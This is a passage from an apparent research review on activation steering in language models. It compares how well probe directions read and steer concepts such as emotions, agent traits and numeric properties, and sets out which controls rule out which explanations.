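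A better test uses two quantities that are negatively correlated in the real world, such as elevation and population. Steering along a direction that represents elevation should raise the model's answer for elevation and lower its answer for population, whereas a direction for larger numbers in general should raise both.

### Do directions that read well also steer well?

If the model uses a direction to represent a concept, the direction should both respond to the concept in the input and produce it in the output. Sofroniew and colleagues found close agreement between the two for 35 emotion vectors. For each vector, they calculated the correlation between activation along it and Claude's preference for the 64 activities, expressed as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added the vector while the model read about half of the activities, and measured how much those activities'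 Elo scores changed.

Adding the "blissful" vector, whose correlation with preference was 0.71, raised the scores by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, this turns an even choice into a 77% preference. The "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74 and lowered the scores by 303 points, which turns an even choice into a 15% preference. Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect well (r = 0.85).

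All the vectors had the same strength, so this is not a dose-response curve. It also doesn't show that each vector represents its own emotion. A shared pleasantness component would be enough to make every pleasant vector both track and increase preference. Removing that component from all 35 vectors and repeating the test would show whether anything more specific contributes.

For each of five traits in an AI agent, Yap trained a linear probe to predict from activations whether a prompt was meant to bring out the trait, then converted the probe into a steering vector. The risk calibration probe explained about 80% of the variation in the labels of new prompts (R² = 0.795), but its vector did not increase the number of proactive tool calls. The deference probe had a lower R² of 0.737, yet its vector increased these calls with an effect size of 0.80. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts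 the trait without helping to cause it.

The conclusion depends on what counts as success. If success is measured by proactive calls, the deference vector succeeded by making the model less deferential. The risk vector did raise Yap's own measure of risk, which is the share of tool calls that run code or write files. The table shows effect sizes at α = 2, with the vectors added at every token.

| Vector | Effect on its own measure | Largest effect on another measure |
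|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy), −0.68 (deference) |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy), −1.29 (deference) |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy), −1.29 (deference) |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) |

Every vector affected some other trait more than its own, and two moved their own trait the wrong way. Yap infers that all five mainly move the model along one axis, from asking the user to acting alone. The measures exaggerate this pattern, because the autonomy and deference scores both record whether the model asked the user anything, but in opposite directions. But tool use and risk are measured separately, and all five vectors raised both, though the persistence and risk calibration vectors raised tool use only slightly.

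Heinzerling and Inui's results for Llama 2 13B also show a mismatch:

| Property | Reading (R²) | Steering (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Elevation has the lowest R² of these properties but the highest steering correlation. The two columns are not strictly comparable, since R² uses 3 to 17 components together and depends on exact values, while the steering correlation uses one component and depends only on order. Still, we would expect this mismatch if the elevation direction partly represented larger numbers in general, because such a direction would raise the model's answers smoothly without predicting a particular town's elevation.

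A large gap between two groups of activations does not guarantee good steering either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap and the trait scores of steered answers. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the groups were better separated, but measured separation with d′, which also accounts for the spread within each group.

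### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any push of this size has the same effect | The vector represents a related concept or an answer format |
| Vectors for related concepts | The effect comes from something those concepts share | The vector represents something that none of the comparison vectors contains |
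| Remapped labels | The vector favours a particular letter or word | The vector promotes a different concept that leads to the same answer |
| A second measure of behaviour | The effect is limited to one test | A broader concept affects both measures |

Researchers need to run the comparison vectors at every dose. Suppose a fear vector and an anger vector can both make all of a model's stories frightening, but the fear vector's midpoint is 20 and the anger vector's is 80. With the logistic formula and h = 2, the fear vector makes 50% of stories frightening at dose 20 and the anger vector only 6%, which looks like strong evidence of specificity. At dose 160, the figures are 98% and 80%.

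The test also needs enough random vectors. A steering vector no better than a random one would still have the largest effect in a comparison with ten random vectors one time in 11, or 9% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 19 random vectors. Even then, a larger effect than all of them shows only that the direction matters, since on Qwen the function vector for the wrong task also did much better than a random vector.

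Choosing related concepts takes more judgement. For a fear direction, sensible comparisons would include anger, surprise and general unpleasantness. Researchers can't rely on cosines to predict which of these vectors will have similar effects. Raj found that the cosine between two behaviours' vectors only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour changed the other.

A second measure is most useful when the competing explanations predict different results. A vector that made a model contradict everything would also lower its sycophancy score. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, the model gave the correct fact for all 16, just as it did without steering. Sixteen claims is a small sample, and the AI reviewer that graded the answers knew which vector had produced each one, but the result is hard to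 reconcile with a vector for general contrariness.
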